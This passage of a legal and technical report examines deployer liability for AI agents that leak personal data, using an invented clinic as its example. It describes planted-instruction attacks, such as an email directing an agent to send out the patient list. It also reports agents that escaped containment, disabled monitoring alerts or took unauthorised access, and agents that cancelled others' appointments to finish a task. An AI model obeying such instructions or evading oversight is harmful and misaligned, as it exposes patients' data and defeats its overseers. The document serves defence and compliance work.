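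The judgment gives less guidance on what security would have been enough. The company had admitted its failings, so nobody argued that its security was reasonable. The judge assessed the failings together and did not say whether any one of them, such as missing encryption, would have broken the law by itself. Contested cases could provide better guidance. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* notes that the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, has also sued the health insurer Medibank and the telecoms company Optus over breaches that each affected more than 9.5 million people. Penalties for newer breaches could be much larger. According to the OAIC, the maximum for each violation can now reach A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or 30% of turnover.

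### Six regimes compared

Singapore and India also require reasonable security. Singapore's law lets people sue for loss directly caused by a violation, and the country's Court of Appeal has held that this includes emotional distress. India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* of 2023 gives individuals no right to compensation. Rules made under the Act set minimum safeguards, including access controls and logs that organisations must keep for a year. The Act's main duties start in May 2027 under the timetable that the government announced in November 2025. Until then, an older Indian law allows compensation for loss caused by negligent security for sensitive data.

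The table covers security failings and omits most industry-specific rules. Its information on California's administrative fines comes from the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Administrative Enforcement* (2026).

| | Standard | Who must prove what | Private claims | Maximum penalty | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Security "appropriate to the risk" | Controller must prove its measures were appropriate | Compensation for financial loss or distress | €10m or 2% of worldwide turnover under Article 32; €20m or 4% under Article 5 | Appropriate measures; no responsibility for the event that caused the damage |
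| **UK** | Same as the EU | Controller must demonstrate compliance; claimant must prove negligence | Compensation for financial loss or distress; negligence claims are narrower | £8.7m or 2% of worldwide turnover under Article 32; £17.5m or 4% under Article 5 | Same as the EU |
| **US** | "Reasonable" security; no "unfair" practices | Claimant or regulator must prove the failing; defendant must prove a framework defence | Negligence in some states; fixed sums in California | No single maximum; in California, $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional or knowingly involving under-16s, before inflation | Reasonable care; following a framework in some states |
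| **Australia** | "Such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" | Regulator must prove the failing | Complaint to the regulator, which can award compensation; lawsuits for serious invasions of privacy require intent or recklessness | A$50m, three times the benefit or 30% of turnover, whichever is greatest, for serious violations | Steps that were reasonable as a whole |
| **Singapore** | "Reasonable security arrangements" | Regulator or claimant must prove the failing | Compensation for direct loss, including distress | S$1m or, for larger organisations, 10% of turnover in Singapore if higher | Reasonable arrangements |
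| **India** (2023 Act) | "Reasonable security safeguards" | Data Protection Board must find a significant violation | None | ₹2.5bn | Reasonable safeguards |

The EU would treat the clinic most strictly, because the clinic would have to prove that its safeguards were appropriate. An American patient would instead have to show what the clinic had done wrong. UK courts may follow the EU ruling on this point but do not have to.

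A clinic that was clearly careless could pay more in California. If an attacker had viewed all 40,000 patients' records, claims at $1,000 each would come to $40 million, even if no patient had lost any money.

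## Which agent failures a deployer is expected to foresee

In negligence, only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact course of events. The clinic's agent, for example, might read about Joan Pryce's dizziness, confuse her with another patient and attach that patient's medication list to the reply. If that patient sued, the clinic would probably argue that nobody could have predicted the accident, but that defence usually fails.

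### The kind of harm and how it came about

The best-known British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and badly burned the younger boy. His claim succeeded because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

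Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a judge describes it. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the cover reacted with the heat, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the worker lost. The two decisions are hard to reconcile.

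Pryce's lawyer would say that the clinic sent health information to the wrong patient, a mistake clinics have long made with letters. The clinic's lawyer would describe a language model making a series of odd inferences. Pryce's version would probably prevail because it describes the harm she suffered rather than how it happened.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how American negligence law should apply this rule to autonomous agents. The article concerns personal injury claims against developers, but much of its analysis also applies to claims against deployers over data leaks.

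American courts may consider foreseeability at three points. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty, and states differ widely on the role foreseeability plays in that decision. Arizona and Wisconsin leave it out, Oregon in effect presumes it, and New York looks closely at the facts of each case. A jury then decides whether the defendant was careless, considering how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The precise injury does not matter here. Abungu gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally careless.

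The jury must also decide whether the carelessness and the injury were closely enough connected, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause. The injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". According to Abungu, a claim can fail here if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. But the cases the article cites for the last two limits both favoured the injured person. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander as the taxi was being removed. The courts found both injuries foreseeable, though both were more unusual than a misdirected email.

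Abungu's main concern is that judges in states like New York may dismiss claims before a jury hears them. Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that it owed the patient no duty because nobody would have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and the judge might agree. Abungu wants judges who are deciding on duty to accept that an agent can foreseeably injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care.

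Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability because their agents are unpredictable, since they chose to make them that way. They could have built simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but preferred complex models because they perform better. The fact that the whole industry builds agents this way does not excuse them, because an industry's custom can itself be careless, as Learned Hand held in the case of the tugs without radios.

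This argument is not entirely convincing against developers. No decision tree could have understood Pryce's email, so they had to choose between an unpredictable agent and no agent. The argument is stronger against the clinic, which could have used an online booking form. Because the clinic chose a system that plans its own steps, it is in a weak position to complain that one of them was strange.

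Abungu also answers an objection from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who say that liability for unforeseeable harm achieves little because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability, and that developers could take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. Deployers can take general precautions even more easily. If the clinic's agent cannot open medication lists, it cannot attach one to an email, whatever might otherwise have caused it to.

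The proposal would directly help few victims of data leaks. It excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help a patient who lost money to fraud. A patient who developed a psychiatric illness after a leak might have a better argument, because Abungu counts harm to mental well-being as personal injury.

### Four kinds of failure and the warnings about them

A defendant cannot easily call a risk unforeseeable once someone has published a warning about it. Courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, so the date of the warning matters. A clinic with six staff should read its own regulator's guidance and whatever its supplier says about known weaknesses, but nobody would expect it to have read the programmers' forum that the ICO cited against Ticketmaster. Guidance from another country does not bind the clinic, but it helps show that the risk was public knowledge.

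Most of the failures that concern the clinic fall into four kinds: following planted instructions, disclosing data to the wrong person, going beyond the task, and keeping data too long.

Suppose a clinic's AI agent receives a message that looks like a pharmacy's query but includes a line telling it to send tomorrow's patient list to an outside address, and the agent obeys. In August 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a similar attack on a bank's AI assistant, in which a thief hides instructions in the reference line of a payment. In February 2026 the AEPD issued guidance specifically on agents, which warned that websites, emails and documents could contain malicious instructions, according to the law firm Letslaw's summary, *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*. The guidance was meant for organisations considering whether to use agents, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD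 details specific vulnerabilities of agentic AI in personal data* (23 February 2026). A clinic that connected an agent to its mailbox that spring would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

Sending Joan Pryce's medication list to the other Pryce is an even more familiar mistake, because people made it long before agents did. Sending personal data to the wrong recipient was a frequent type of breach in the AEPD's 2025 figures, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breach notifications in 2025*. In February 2026, the AEPD warned in its guidance that agents may also forward more data than necessary or cause "shadow leaks", in which someone can piece together confidential information from partial outputs. For example, the agent might tell Joan's employer only that she has an appointment at three on Thursday. If the clinic's website lists a heart specialist at that hour,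 the employer can guess that she is seeing one.

An agent exceeds its task when it does something nobody asked for in order to finish the job. If Pryce wants an afternoon appointment and none is free, the agent might cancel someone else's. Abungu noted in an article published online on 7 April 2026 that agents can find unintended shortcuts to their objectives. The most prominent warnings came that July. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on the 21st, and around the same time Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*).

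A reasonable clinic should expect its booking agent to use the access it already has. An agent with permission to edit the calendar can cancel a stranger's appointment without hacking anything. The disclosures above do not mean that every deployer should also expect its agent to hack another company. Two of the world's leading AI companies had built those models, which were undergoing tests, and a judge would probably think a clinic's circumstances very different.

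Agents can also keep data for too long. Suppose the clinic's agent has stored the note "Pryce: afternoons only, dizzy on tablets". Pryce changes her tablets in spring, but in autumn the agent still doesn't offer her morning appointments, and it explains why in a message to a new receptionist. The GDPR has limited how long organisations may keep personal data since May 2018, and the AEPD's February 2026 guidance applied this limit to agents. The guidance recommended dividing an agent's memory into compartments, setting retention periods and cleaning out stored data, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*.

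The AEPD also pointed out that introducing an agent can change how long an organisation keeps data, which may require the organisation to revise its record of processing activities (apd.cat, *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*). On 27 October the regulator published ten recommendations, which included reviewing an agent's permissions, memory and history (Zahinos Gonzalez, 2026, *Saltan las alarmas por las posibles vulneraciones de seguridad de la IA*). Keeping an outdated note without a purpose breaches the GDPR, even though it may cause no harm that a negligence court would recognise. Keeping unneeded data also makes the other failures worse, because an agent that obeys a malicious email can send out everything it has stored.

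A published warning does not prove that the clinic was careless. The risk may be remote, or the only effective precaution may cost too much, and researchers' measurements of how often agents fail are relevant to both questions. Some warnings are too vague to help a patient prove carelessness. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not specify which mistakes a clinic should prevent, whereas the AEPD's warning about instructions in emails identifies the danger and where to look for it. Judges may still disagree about similar accidents. Abungu cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who think it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable.

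### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, which is also the subject of LASST's suit. A central issue is what OpenAI should have foreseen. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

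The state alleges that OpenAI received earlier warnings in May and June. It also alleges that the company's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, as Katz (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Only the escapes that OpenAI knew about before the July attack could have served as warnings.

The complaint also cites events after July. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Neither publication can show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but both could support the state's argument that the danger continues.

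California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and that its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Because these are not negligence claims, the state does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim. It wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

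OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not unusually bad, but not that the attack was unforeseeable, unless the labs identified the problem only after July.

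No court has ruled on California's claims. The case also concerns a developer's testing of experimental models, not a deployer's service to customers. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), refers to OpenAI's "unsafe experiments", a phrase that would hardly fit a clinic using a commercial product to book appointments. A ruling against OpenAI would not determine how carefully the clinic must supervise its agent.

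A patient could still use the state's reasoning about earlier warnings. Earlier incidents at the clinic would be stronger evidence than incidents at OpenAI, because they would involve the same agent doing the same job with the same permissions.

### When the attacker has an agent

Organisations also have to consider what other people's agents might do to them, even if they use none themselves. On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had received its first report of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*). The attacker's agent looked for weaknesses in generic files, logged in to the organisation's system and searched an application by itself until it found a flaw. It then used the flaw to change personal data and reach invoices.

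Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director, cautioned that these details came from the affected organisation and needed further analysis. The regulator named neither the organisation nor the AI model. Pérez Bes added that the attacker's choice of a model did not mean its provider had designed it for malicious use, and that a single report could not establish a trend. But Markovic notes that Google's threat researchers have also found attackers automating the search for vulnerabilities and the theft of login details, with less human involvement.

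Most of these techniques are old, but they have become faster and cheaper to use. In large cyberattacks on Spanish organisations in 2025, attackers most often got in with a stolen login, and the AEPD considered two-factor authentication the most effective protection against this. In the AEPD's *Offensive AI*, published on 28 September, the regulator says that attackers now exploit flaws almost as soon as they are discovered, and that agents have cut the average time between entering a system and taking data to minutes.

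Even the four-hour response that would probably have saved Capita could be too slow against an agent that fast. Scheduling a security repair for six months later, as the start-up in the Sedona Conference's example does, would also be harder to defend.

To illustrate the change in cost, the AEPD describes engineers who for four or five years could not explain a crash that occurred about once in a million runs of their software. An AI system traced it to a bug in a supplier's code. People could have done the same analysis, but the engineers thought it "economically irrational to attempt". Attackers make similar calculations. A small clinic might once have assumed that no skilled hacker would spend days studying its systems, but that assumption is no longer safe if an agent can do the work cheaply. The probability of harm in Hand's formula has then risen, so a safeguard that was not worth its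 price last year may be now.

Pérez Bes says organisations should name AI-assisted attacks in their risk analyses, because a general reference to malware, phishing or unauthorised access is no longer enough. They should also check whether procedures designed for human attackers are fast enough, and pay closer attention to logins. But Pérez Bes says the fundamentals remain the same, including holding less data, limiting access, fixing flaws and controlling suppliers. The clinic therefore can't rely on attackers being slow or uninterested, though it doesn't need to predict what an attacker's agent will do next.

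These announcements affect what a court can expect of organisations from now on. It would be unfair to judge a clinic attacked in 2024 by what the AEPD said in September 2026, but a clinic attacked in 2027 would have much more trouble claiming that nobody had warned it.

Spain's breach figures are weaker evidence of a growing threat from AI. The AEPD's *Informe brechas junio 2026* (2026) records 518 breach notifications in June 2026, up from 227 a year earlier, with a peak of 786 in March. More diligent reporting, or an attack on one supplier with many customers, could explain much of the increase.

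The breakdown by type is more useful to the clinic. In June, 418 breaches involved confidentiality, while only 20 involved integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data. The attacker's agent in the September report compromised both, so an organisation that plans only for leaks overlooks part of the risk. If an intruder changed Joan Pryce's email address in the clinic's records, her next confirmation could go to a stranger even though the clinic's own agent was working as intended.

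## Limiting what an agent can read, remember and send

The clinic can limit what the agent can do when someone deceives it or it makes a mistake. These limits matter because the clinic cannot stop strangers from emailing it, and no supplier can promise that an agent will ignore every instruction hidden in a message. The AEPD's February 2026 guidance gives detailed advice on how to set these limits.

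### The Spanish guidance

The AEPD lists eighteen threats, fifteen of them under processing that the organisation has authorised. Most of these need no attacker. An agent that reads a shared folder may collect data about people who have nothing to do with its task, or pass on a document whose hidden metadata names the author. An agent that searches the web without limits may compile a report on someone from hundreds of pages. Agents can also reinforce their own errors. If the clinic's agent offers Joan Pryce only afternoon appointments and records each one she accepts, its notes will eventually suggest that she always wants afternoons. The other three threats are planted instructions, failures of or attacks on outside services, and theft of what the agent has stored.

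The AEPD advises organisations to accept that failures will happen and plan to limit the damage. Many of its measures are ordinary software around the language model, so they still work when an attacker has manipulated the model.

An organisation can keep a catalogue of the tools that the agent may use for each kind of task, and have the software refuse calls to anything else. The clinic's agent then could not paste a Polish patient's message into a free translation site. The catalogue also blocks calls to non-existent services, which language models sometimes invent. The AEPD recommends also checking what the agent sends to approved tools. If the booking system accepts only a date, a time and a patient number, the agent cannot write "dizzy on blood pressure medication" in a box that the text-message supplier will read.

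When a tool has to accept free text, the organisation can filter the data that passes between steps. The filter searches for details such as diagnoses or identity numbers, then removes them, blocks the message or alerts someone. The AEPD suggests using small language models for this. Filters can miss personal data and flag harmless text. For example, a filter might miss "see you at the heart clinic", which reveals a condition without naming one.

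The AEPD also recommends hard step limits, which end a task after a set number of actions, and circuit breakers, which end it when the agent does something abnormal, such as looping or opening a large amount of data. Moving an appointment might take the clinic's agent six actions, so the software could halt any task once the agent had taken twenty actions or opened a fourth patient's record. The agent could still look up both patients named Pryce, but not copy the whole database.

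None of these measures is compulsory in itself. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) points out that the guidance is not an enforcement ruling, and the AEPD calls it an introductory study that does not try to be exhaustive. The guidance does not decide whether any particular use of an agent is lawful. The AEPD also warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". But the GDPR duties behind the guidance bind a clinic in Spain, so a regulator could fairly ask what the clinic had done in place of a measure it left out.

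### Two warnings about broad access

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told organisations and individuals not to use OpenClaw or similar open-source agents on systems that hold confidential or privacy-sensitive data, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer. Users give it full access to their email, files and online services so that it can act without asking each time.

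The authority relied on security researchers who found that about a fifth of the available plug-ins appeared to contain malware that steals logins or cryptocurrency. Other flaws let an attacker take over the computer remotely, and a user who chose the wrong settings could expose personal data to the public without realising it. The authority said that running an agent locally does not in itself make it secure. It advised people who kept using such agents to be careful with plug-ins, strictly limit access and replace any login that might have leaked.

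This warning was about one kind of product at one time, not every agent, but it would cover a receptionist who connected OpenClaw to the clinic's mailbox without asking.

In its October advice for individual users, *Cuidado con lo que le confías* ("be careful what you entrust to it"), Spain's AEPD tells them not to give an agent standing permission to act without asking (the "always allow" option) unless they really need to and understand what it covers. Europa Press reported this under the headline *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The AEPD also distinguishes permission to read from permission to send, change or delete. It adds that users can guide an agent by writing limits into an instruction, but that these limits do not replace permissions and confirmations.

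It would be awkward for the clinic to take less care with its patients' data than the regulator's leaflet asks consumers to take with their own, although the leaflet does not set the standard for a medical practice.

### The rule of 2

Both Spanish documents adopt the rule of 2, under which an unsupervised agent should combine at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and power to act or send data out. The idea comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's rule, programmers should not combine all three of untrustworthy input, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privileges. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" for AI agents of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, drew on both ideas. Its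 third item covers changing things as well as sending data, while Willison's covers only sending data.

Meta reasons that the worst attacks succeed only if a planted instruction reaches the agent, the agent has access to something valuable, and it can then send that out or act on it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the attack from succeeding. Meta applies the rule to each session, the period during which an agent works from the same accumulated text. If a task needs all three things in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the organisation must have another reliable check. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

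The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that answers email automatically. The agent accepts messages that may contain an attack, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts by itself. The AEPD says nobody should allow this configuration, which is almost exactly the clinic's. It also counts rewriting the agent's own long-term memory as acting. If the clinic switched off outgoing email but let the agent keep updating its notes unsupervised, the agent would still have all three risk factors.

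The rule is only a minimum. Meta says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and the AEPD describes it as a starting point that covers only cybersecurity. An agent that accepted input only from trusted sources would comply with the rule but could still send Joan Pryce's medication list to the other Pryce. An agent with no access to sensitive data would also comply, but a stranger might still persuade it to cancel appointments.

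### Three redesigns of the clinic's agent

The clinic can follow the rule by removing any one of the three risk factors. Each option makes the agent less useful in a different way.

To remove untrusted input, the clinic could disconnect the agent from the mailbox and have it work from an online form. Patients would log in, choose "move my appointment" and pick from lists of days and times. The agent could still consult the patient's record and confirm the change, even at midnight. But Pryce could not explain that her tablets make her dizzy until noon, or ask for a copy to go to her daughter. Patients who could not manage the login would have to phone. An ordinary booking program could also do most of the agent's remaining work.

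The clinic could keep accepting email, but only from patients' registered addresses. This is a much weaker safeguard, because an attacker can forge an address or break into a patient's account, and an honest patient may forward a message containing planted instructions. Meta suggests limiting its hypothetical email assistant to trustworthy senders such as close friends. That may suit one person's inbox, but the clinic has 40,000 past and present patients.

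To limit the agent's access to sensitive data, the clinic could let it handle new emails but not see patient records or older messages. The software would start a new session for each email. The agent could look up only free times in the booking system. To move an appointment, a patient would have to give a booking reference, which the booking system would check. Pryce would get her answer on Monday night if she had the reference to hand. But the agent could not remind her when her appointment was or detect that she needed a longer one.

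This redesign does not strictly satisfy the rule, because Pryce's email itself contains health data. But the agent would see only what the sender had just written, and the software could let it reply only to the sender. An attacker who planted an instruction would get back little more than their own email.

The clinic could remove the agent's power to act by having it read the email and the record, then prepare a reply and a proposed change for a receptionist to approve. The agent could still notice that Pryce needed a longer appointment. However, Pryce would have to wait until Tuesday, and approval would cost the clinic €60,000 a year in the invented figures used earlier. The receptionist would also read about Pryce's dizziness. According to the AEPD, one possible advantage of agents is that they can use sensitive data without exposing it to human staff, and this redesign would give up some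 of that advantage.

Cutting the agent off from the records looks like the best choice for a small clinic. Patients still get immediate answers to the most common request, and the clinic pays no extra wages. For more complicated messages, the clinic could start a separate session in which the agent can read the relevant record but only draft a reply.

### Limits on access, logins and memory

To apply least privilege, the clinic lists the agent's tasks and what each one requires. To move an appointment, for example, the agent needs to read the booking's date, length and doctor, and to change the date. The clinic or its supplier then creates an account for the agent alone, with only those permissions. If the agent requests the doctor's notes, the records system refuses because the account lacks permission. This works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

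The AEPD applies the same principle to the steps within a task. When an agent answers an email, the step that checks the reply's grammar does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the reply needs the name but does not need to analyse the text.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone steals the agent's login:

1. At the start of a task, the agent's software asks an identity service for access.
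2. The service checks which agent is asking and what the task allows.
3. It issues a digital token that works only for the booking system and expires in, say, ten minutes.
4. The booking system checks the token each time the agent makes a request, and refuses once it has expired.

A thief who finds the token the next day cannot use it. The AEPD also recommends that agents not pass their privileges to other agents, except in processes defined and authorised in advance.

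Short-lived credentials do not help if a malicious email misleads the agent before they expire. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The credential therefore also has to be limited to the actions the agent needs for its task.

Memory can have similar limits. The clinic's software could file the note about afternoons under Joan Pryce's patient number and delete it on a set expiry date. When she next writes, the software would retrieve only the notes filed under that number and put them in the prompt, so the language model would not receive any notes about the other Pryce. This depends on identifying the right patient first, so the software should match a date of birth or booking reference as well as a surname.

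The AEPD recommends switching off long-term memory for risky steps, which keeps the agent from storing planted instructions and unnecessary personal data. It distinguishes this from telling the agent in a prompt to disregard what it has stored. It also suggests automatically checking memory for outdated or inconsistent entries and for login details the agent no longer needs. In its October advice, the AEPD warned that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and removing a connected app have different effects, so users can easily misunderstand what they have erased. If Pryce asked the clinic to erase the note, staff would need to know everywhere the agent had put it.

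### Keeping strangers' text away from the controls

The limits described so far reduce the damage a deceived agent can do. Organisations can also prevent the part of the system that reads strangers' text from controlling anything important. The AEPD recommends strict separation between data and instructions, and suggests fixing the main steps of a task in ordinary code and leaving only the details to the agent.

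At the clinic, this could work as follows:

1. The software gives Pryce's email to a language model that has no tools and no access to records.
2. The model fills in a short form: move an appointment, currently Thursday, afternoon preferred.
3. Ordinary code checks each answer against a list of permitted values and discards anything else.
4. A separate component, which never receives the email, uses the form to find a free time and make the change.
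5. The software puts the new time into a standard reply.

If an email contains an instruction to send out tomorrow's patient list, the form has no place for it. An attacker could still submit a false request in the correct format, so the clinic would need to check the booking reference. The system would also be less flexible. Pryce's request to copy in her daughter would not fit the form, so a receptionist would have to handle it.

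*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible system called CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each action. For example, a rule could prevent the system from sending a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's email.

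CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a fairly small loss for protection that does not depend on a model recognising an attack. But the guarantees are only as good as the security rules, which someone has to write.

### How often agents fail in tests

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions and add detectors for them. These defences help, but how much depends heavily on the test. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic ran 123 test cases on an agent that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for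 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said that even this was a meaningful risk.

The same model did worse in a test by the security company Gray Swan that included only very strong attacks. According to Anthropic's published results, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time when allowed one attempt, 33.6% when allowed ten, and 63% when allowed a hundred. Repeated attempts matter to the clinic because an attacker can easily send a hundred emails.

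Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) report a much larger trial in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants in a public competition made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about one in thirty, succeeded.

Defences can also look better in their developers' tests than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If a supplier tells the clinic that its detector stops 99% of attacks, the clinic should ask whether the testers tried to get around it.

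Agents also disclose information when nobody is attacking them. In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks that required working with other agents while keeping some information private. OpenAI's GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, despite explicit instructions not to. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), by Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, tested agents on simulated sales and customer service work. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality by default. Mentioning it in their prompts helped, but often made them worse at their tasks.

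Twenty researchers observed six agents built with OpenClaw for a study called "Agents of Chaos", according to Gulf News' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*. A Khaleej Times article with the same title (2026) mentions a dozen potentially dangerous actions by such systems, including deleting an email inbox and sharing personal information. A study of so few agents can show what may go wrong, but not how often.

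Developers have released newer models since most of these tests, and those may do better. But the AEPD still warned in October 2026 that no measure eliminates the risk from hidden instructions. It concluded that the best protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do, and the test results support that conclusion.

### Which safeguards would be hard to leave out

Several of these limits would easily pass the test that compares a safeguard's cost with the risk it removes. If its software supports them, the clinic could probably set up the following in a day or two:

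- a separate account for the agent, with no access to doctors' notes or staff pay
- a list of approved tools
- a block on attachments, and on replies to any address that the patient has not registered
- a cap on the number of records that the agent can open in one task
- an expiry date for everything it stores about a patient

None of these depends on the model's ability to recognise an attack. The account and the block on attachments would also have kept Joan Pryce's medication list away from the other Pryce. The clinic would find it hardest to defend an agent with all three risk factors and no human check, because the AEPD's example of what not to allow is almost identical.

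If a product lacks these controls, the clinic can choose a different one or give the agent less to do. The AEPD tells individual users who cannot restrict an assistant's access to consider whether the task justifies connecting the whole service, and a clinic should be able to answer the same question in writing.

Whether a small clinic must use short-lived credentials is less clear, because an old booking system may not support them. If it doesn't, the clinic could at least change the agent's key regularly and have the system accept it only from the supplier's servers. A hosting company that serves hundreds of clinics would have less excuse for using permanent keys.

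The developer is better placed to build something like CaMeL, because it can spread the cost over all its customers. Nobody could reasonably expect that of a practice with six staff. The clinic should use a detector for planted instructions if its product includes one, and should tell the agent to keep patients' information confidential, since this takes little effort. But given the results in *MAGPIE* and *The Attacker Moves Second*, it could not credibly present either as its main safeguard.

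## Testing, human approval and monitoring

The clinic may believe that its agent cannot open doctors' notes when it can, perhaps because a supplier's update has reset the account's permissions. The clinic has to test the agent's limits before it goes live and keep monitoring it afterwards. It will still want a person to decide on some actions.

### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, particularly if it uses new technology. Large-scale use of health data always needs one. A recital suggests that one doctor's patient records are not large-scale, but a clinic with records on 40,000 people can hardly rely on that. In their guidelines, EU regulators list nine signs of high risk and say that two usually make an assessment necessary. The clinic's agent shows at least three, because it applies innovative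 technology to health data about people who may be vulnerable.

The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to address them. Processing is difficult to describe when an agent plans its own steps, so the clinic can instead describe the agent's boundaries by listing every system and outside service it can reach, what it can read, change or send in each, and what it stores. The clinic should also explain why an online booking form would not be enough.

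The section on risks is more useful if it describes specific accidents that could affect specific people, such as Joan Pryce's medication list reaching a colleague. For each accident, the clinic can name the safeguard, the person responsible for it and the test that showed it worked. If a high risk remains, the clinic must consult the regulator before starting.

Deployers have to get some of this information from the supplier. DSCI, an Indian industry body, reports in its *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* that Singapore's proposed guidelines on generative AI would make deployers primarily responsible for choosing systems that can comply. Deployers would also be expected to obtain enough information about the supplier's safeguards.

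Article 35 also requires a review at least whenever the risk changes. Connecting the agent to the clinic's payment system clearly calls for a fresh assessment, because the agent could then cause a kind of harm that the original assessment did not cover. The need is less obvious when the clinic switches to a new model, since the agent may behave differently even though its permissions stay the same. The clinic could rerun its tests, record the results and revise the assessment if they differ from the earlier ones.

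### An untested mailing in Singapore

On 25 April 2026, a marketing email from Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses (Chee, 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*). An employee had asked a generative AI tool to write a program that would send a "mass e-mail using a local list" in batches. The program differed from the correct code by a couple of brackets, and it put 1,000 customers in each message, where they could all see one another's addresses.

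This was the first AI-related breach reported to Singapore's regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The fault lay in ordinary code that an AI tool had written. No agent was involved, and no AI system handled the addresses. The PDPC said the tool had not malfunctioned and attributed the breach to "human error", because the prompt had not asked for the addresses to be hidden. That slightly understates the tool's part in the breach, since a competent programmer would probably have hidden them without being told.

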